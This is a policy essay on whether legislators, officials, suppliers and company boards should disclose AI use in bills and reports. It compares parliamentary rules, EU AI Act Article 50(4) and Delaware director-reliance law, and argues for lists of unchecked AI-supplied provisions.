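The House of Commons employs its officials, so it can instruct them more easily than it can instruct MPs. Davies (2026), in *Experimentation with and governance of use of AI within the UK Parliament*, reports that all staff groups have received guidance on using AI to summarise and draft. But according to an official answer in Parallel Parliament's *House of Commons* (2025), the Commons keeps no record of how people use Copilot Chat, the Microsoft assistant available to every parliamentary account holder, so an MP who wanted to declare exactly what it had contributed to a bill would need to have saved the chat.

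There is even less evidence of rules for the Swedish parliament, the Riksdag. Suvanto and colleagues, who found undeclared AI text in both parliaments, cite the IPU's guidelines and some British government advice, but no rule of the Riksdag's own. In Swedish local government, Töreboda kommun's guideline on which AI services people may use, *Riktlinje för användning av AI*, applies to elected representatives as well as employees.

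France's National Assembly requires its staff to tell members when they have used AI. The IPU's *Transforming Parliaments webinar series* (2026) describes the charter that sets this rule, which the Assembly's president and governing Bureau approved and which also requires staff to check all AI-assisted work. Members do not have to disclose their own use of AI, so they may not learn that a colleague used it to write a bill.

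The Italian Chamber of Deputies has come closest to asking the same of members. A committee began considering draft guidelines for deputies on 30 July 2026, with adoption scheduled for September, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Human oversight and content creators always remaining responsible for content*. Deputies would have to disclose AI use that had a significant impact on material meant for people outside the Chamber. That covers a press release but may not cover an amendment that a deputy hands to colleagues in committee. The draft consists of recommendations, so a deputy who ignored it would probably face no penalty.

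Parliaments are willing to impose rules on their members when confidential data is at risk. Cyber Daily's *EU Parliament prohibits AI features on lawmaker devices to mitigate cyber risk* (2026) reports that the European Parliament blocked built-in AI features on lawmakers' devices in February 2026. Requiring members to declare AI use in a bill is more delicate, because a parliament that rejected bills for lacking a declaration would be stopping elected members from proposing laws. Instead of rejecting the bill, the clerk who receives it could ask whether an AI supplied any of its provisions, and print the sponsor's answer, or the words "no answer", above the text.

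Many members would probably prefer not to say whether they use AI. Westminster Brief reports that an MP told the Commons that 80% of the public, in a Brunel University poll, rejected the idea of AI assisting parliamentarians or replacing their judgement. That question combines two very different uses of AI. In another survey, which Suvanto and colleagues cite, nearly half of British respondents didn't support parliamentarians using AI assistants. This result is milder, but it still gives politicians a good reason not to mention their AI use unless asked.

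### A declared AI bill in Santa Catarina

Some legislators declare AI use anyway. In February 2023, four months before Rosário prompted ChatGPT, a member of the state assembly of Santa Catarina, also in southern Brazil, filed a bill drafted by a similar chatbot. The bill would require the state to publish its medicine stocks every month. The member announced the AI's role from the rostrum when presenting the bill. Legal staff in the member's office had already reviewed and changed the text.

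Silveira e Silva (2026), an adviser to the Brazilian Senate writing in a personal capacity, compares the Santa Catarina bill with Porto Alegre's in *Fluência sem compreensão* ("Fluency without comprehension"). The two bills were drafted with similar tools at about the same time. He attributes the difference between the cases to the declaration of AI use and an early legal review that changed the text. He admits that two cases, partly reconstructed from press reports, can only illustrate this. The Santa Catarina case does show that a legislator could declare an AI draft and still file it, which suggests that Rosário had less need to stay silent about using AI.

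Silveira e Silva also writes that Rosário didn't conceal anything, because he boasted publicly about using ChatGPT. But Rosário boasted only after the mayor had signed the law. It is still sensible to conclude that legislatures don't need software to detect AI use by people who are proud of it, and that they could learn a lot by asking people about AI use when they file proposals.

At the time of the study, in August 2026, no Brazilian legislature, national or local, required anyone to declare AI use in bills. Brazil's Congress has been working since 2023 on a law that would require transparency and human oversight from companies and public bodies that use AI in sensitive settings. It hasn't applied the same standards to its own bills.

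Declarations of AI use may be most immediately useful to the lawyers who tidy up bills. Silveira e Silva describes testimony from Warren Burke, who heads the office that drafts bills for the US House of Representatives. Burke expects AI to increase the office's work, because drafts from outside the office, whether written by a person or a computer, usually take much longer to review and correct. The office also offers a faster service that puts finished text into legislative form without legal analysis, and more than 200 bills and resolutions have gone through it.

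The faster service made sense when a finished text usually came from an office with its own lawyers. Now a chatbot can write one in minutes, and a sponsor may submit it before anyone with legal training has read it. If sponsors had to declare AI drafting when they requested the faster service, Burke's office could reserve that service for texts that a lawyer had already reviewed.

### Officials and suppliers

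British government advice is fairly clear about labelling AI use in documents for the public. Suvanto and colleagues quote a framework recommending that government staff "clearly signpost when generative AI has been used to create content". The government's AI Playbook also recommends being open with the public about where officials use AI, according to Edinburgh Napier University's *Calls for greater transparency* (2026). Both are recommendations, and an official could follow them without telling a minister that a chatbot had written a briefing.

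An MP asked about this in May 2026. In his answer, Ian Murray, the minister of state, pointed to the government's Data and AI Ethics Framework, which gives teams detailed guidance and a self-assessment (Parallel Parliament, *Ministers*, 2026). The self-assessment may well make a team more careful, but the minister who receives the team's advice may not see it.

The British government allows AI to help draft legislation but holds a lead human drafter accountable for the draft, according to Parallel Parliament's *Cabinet Office*. Officials use AI mostly to check and criticise drafts, which is probably safer than having it write them. However, a drafter who accepts a model's objection to a clause has still let the model change the law's substance.

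A government has more power over suppliers than over its own ministers' advisers, because it can make payment conditional on contract terms. After the false citations in Deloitte's health report, Newfoundland and Labrador began requiring suppliers to declare how they intend to use AI. This would help an official decide which bid to accept and what to check later, but a supplier's plans can change after it bids. A declaration at the bidding stage would not have covered the tools that Deloitte's Australian staff used on the footnotes shortly before delivery.

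A better term would require the supplier to make a second declaration on delivery, stating which parts an AI produced and who checked each one. The client would withhold part of the fee until it received this declaration. The supplier could still lie, but the client would then have a false declaration as evidence, in addition to a bad footnote.

Since 20 October 2026, anyone who uses generative AI to prepare a document for a case in Australia's workplace tribunal must say when and how they used it, and must check that the document is correct and relevant. The Fair Work Commission's *Use of AI in Commission cases* (2026) sets out these requirements and a further one for witness statements. A worker without a lawyer can still use a chatbot to make a claim, and the tribunal knows from the disclosure to check the citations.

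### Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act

The second part of Article 50(4) of the European Union's AI Act requires "deployers" to disclose that AI generated or manipulated a text if it is "published with the purpose of informing the public on matters of public interest". Deployers are people and organisations that use an AI system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. They are exempt if the text has undergone "human review or editorial control" and somebody "holds editorial responsibility for the publication of the content". Uses that the law authorises to detect or prosecute crime are also exempt.

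The duty has applied since 2 August 2026, as the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems* confirms. A later deadline of 2 December covered only the machine-readable marks that developers of existing AI systems must add to their output. The latest official interpretation is the Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems*, dated 20 July 2026. It isn't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means.

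The maximum fine is €15 million or, for companies, 3% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is the lower of the two amounts. EU institutions can be fined up to €750,000.

Suppose an adviser in a transport ministry has an AI model write a memo recommending a congestion charge, and emails it to the minister without mentioning the model. Article 50(4) doesn't apply, because the memo isn't published. The Commission counts a text as published if a fairly large and indeterminate number of unrelated people can read it, which excludes private professional correspondence and an organisation's internal documents. One of its examples of excluded text is a consultant's AI-altered advice to a client on complying with the law. Article 50(4) therefore doesn't require the adviser to disclose the model's role, even if nobody has checked the memo and the minister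 acts on it.

Now suppose the ministry publishes a 60-page report on the charge, which a model drafted and the ministry's chief economist reviewed. The report informs the public about a matter of public interest, so it needs a label unless the exemption applies. For the exemption to apply, the chief economist must examine the substance and at least check the facts, and the ministry must take legal responsibility for publishing the report. The ministry should also make it easy to find out who holds that responsibility and how to contact them.

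Correcting the grammar, having a second AI review the text, or approving it without engaging with the contents is not enough to qualify for the exemption. The exemption also lapses if someone uses AI to make substantive changes after the review. If an assistant asked a chatbot to shorten the summary and complete the references the night before publication, the chief economist would have to review those parts again or the report would need a label. Late changes of this kind probably caused the errors in Deloitte's Australian report.

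A reader who sees no label can't tell whether a person wrote the report or an expert reviewed an AI draft. The law rests on the assumption that this matters little once someone competent has checked the text, which is reasonable, but the public can't see the check. A ministry that labelled its report would in effect admit that nobody had reviewed it properly, so few ministries will want to use a label, and most will say that someone did review the text. A regulator could ask for evidence of the review, and an invented source in the report would be strong evidence against it, but by then the report would usually have influenced the decision.

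Commissioned reports may also fall outside the duty. According to the Commission, a company that hires an advertising agency without controlling how the agency uses AI isn't a deployer. A ministry that buys a consultant's report might not be one either. The consultant would be a deployer, but could argue that it sent the text to only one client. The Commission expects deployers to use measures such as contracts to make sure their labels reach readers, so a ministry that wants to avoid this argument should require the label in the contract.

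The Act also barely addresses lawmaking. Silveira e Silva cites the legal scholars Rangone and Megale, who point out that the Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI systems for elections and courts but not for writing laws. Article 50(4) might cover bills, since parliaments usually publish them, but it isn't obvious that a bill's purpose is to inform the public, and the Commission's examples don't include bills.

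### Directors who rely on reports

Article 50(4) doesn't cover board papers, because they are internal documents. It does cover an AI-altered report for investors on a listed company's website. The Commission gives such a report as an example of a text that needs a label unless someone has reviewed it.

American law addresses the problem through rules on what directors may rely on. Many large American companies incorporate in Delaware, where section 141(e) of the General Corporation Law protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records or on reports from its officers, employees and board committees. It also protects reliance on outside experts if the company chose the expert with reasonable care and the director reasonably believes the matter is within the expert's competence. Without this protection, directors would have to repeat their accountants' and engineers' work or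 risk personal liability for its mistakes.

Suppose a board pays $200 million for a chain of warehouses because a respected valuation firm forecast rapid growth. The firm took the forecast from a chatbot without checking it or telling the board. The growth never comes, and a shareholder sues the directors. They would probably keep their protection from liability, because they relied on the report in good faith, reasonably believed that valuing companies was within the firm's competence, and chose the firm carefully. These conditions concern what the directors believed and how they chose the firm, so hiding the AI's role doesn't affect them. The company could try to recover its losses from the firm.

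Now suppose the firm had written on the first page that a model produced the forecast and nobody had checked it. This disclosure would have helped shareholders by prompting the board to ask for a proper forecast. But directors who approved the purchase anyway would have found it much harder to argue that they were relying on the firm's expertise. A director who cares mainly about avoiding liability therefore has some reason not to ask how a report was written.

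Courts limit how far directors can rely on what officers tell them. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court ruled against directors who had approved the sale of their company after a 20-minute talk by its chief executive, who hadn't seen the merger agreement he was describing. The court held that the talk didn't count as a report under section 141(e), which requires "good faith, not blind, reliance". An officer who presents an AI-written paper without understanding it is much like that chief executive. If a few questions would have exposed this, the directors may have trouble explaining why they didn't ask any.

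The legal threat to directors is smaller than it sounds, because Delaware lets companies exempt them from damages for mere carelessness, and many companies do. For most boards, avoiding a bad decision, such as buying the wrong warehouses, is a better reason to ask about AI use.

Professional rules can require an expert to disclose AI use even if the board doesn't ask. The American Bar Association advised in Formal Opinion 512 (2024) that lawyers must tell clients about their use of generative AI if asked, and in some cases even if not, such as when its output will influence a significant decision in the client's case. Under the opinion, a lawyer who used a model to estimate a company's chances in court would have to tell the board before it decided whether to settle. The opinion is advisory, and individual states discipline lawyers. Management consultants often have no comparable body to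 discipline them, as the complaint against Deloitte in Newfoundland and Labrador showed.

A board can also make its own rule, such as requiring every paper to name a person who will answer questions at the meeting about each important number. An officer who had copied the numbers from a chatbot would then have to find out where they came from or admit that nobody knew.

### Regulating origin or accountability

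These rules reflect a disagreement about whether to make people disclose a document's origin or make someone answerable for its contents. Burke's remark about drafts by a person or a computer suggests the case for accountability. A wrong cross-reference does the same damage to a law whether a person or a computer wrote it, and the sponsor should have to fix it either way.

The best argument for accountability is that it will still work when nearly every document involves AI and labels have stopped being useful. Suppose 10% of AI-assisted documents contain a serious error, compared with 5% of other documents. If half of all documents involve AI, an AI label should raise a reader's estimate of the risk from 7.5% to 10%. If 95% involve AI, the label should raise it only from 9.75% to 10%. Labeling the few documents that people wrote alone would then be more informative, though anyone could claim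 that label falsely.

Requiring declarations would also add paperwork. Davies reports that the House of Commons has recently received more than 500 written questions on some days, compared with a historical average of about 300. She doesn't say whether AI is the cause. If each question needed a five-minute form about AI, MPs' offices would spend about 42 hours filling in forms on such a day, and the officials who process the questions would soon stop reading them.

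Defenders of disclosure can accept all of this about simple labels. Their best argument is that accountability applies to each document separately, while an AI can influence many at once. If 50 cities take the same clause from one model, each sponsor may check that it is lawful and workable before signing for it. Those separate checks won't reveal that the model tends to favour one side, but a record of where the clause came from could.

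Silveira e Silva also argues on democratic grounds that when a model supplies a deadline or a definition and the sponsor doesn't notice, the law contains a choice that nobody consciously made or had the chance to contest. The sponsor can accept the blame for it afterwards, but can't give colleagues the reasons they should have debated. He may overstate how often legislators knew the reason for every clause before AI, though they could usually find someone who did.

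Accountability also depends on someone being able to find the errors. Silveira e Silva notes that Brazil's Congress has permanent expert staff, while most of the country's 5,570 municipal councils have nothing comparable. Because chatbots are cheap everywhere, he expects the councils least able to check the results to rely on them most. In a council with one part-time lawyer, a sponsor who promises to answer for errors risks little, because nobody will find them. If the sponsor disclosed that a model wrote the tax clauses, the lawyer would at least know to check those first.

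The two approaches are compatible if the sponsor signs for the whole document and lists only the provisions, figures and sources that came from an AI and that nobody competent has checked. This list would stay useful even if every document involved AI, and it would be empty for a well-prepared bill. The sponsor's office would keep a fuller record, including the AI chats, for anyone with a reason to ask for it.

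The list for Rosário's bill would have had two entries: the 30-day deadline and the free water for residents whose meters DMAE replaced late. A councillor could have read it in ten seconds and phoned DMAE, though DMAE might not have answered, since it hadn't replied to Rosário.
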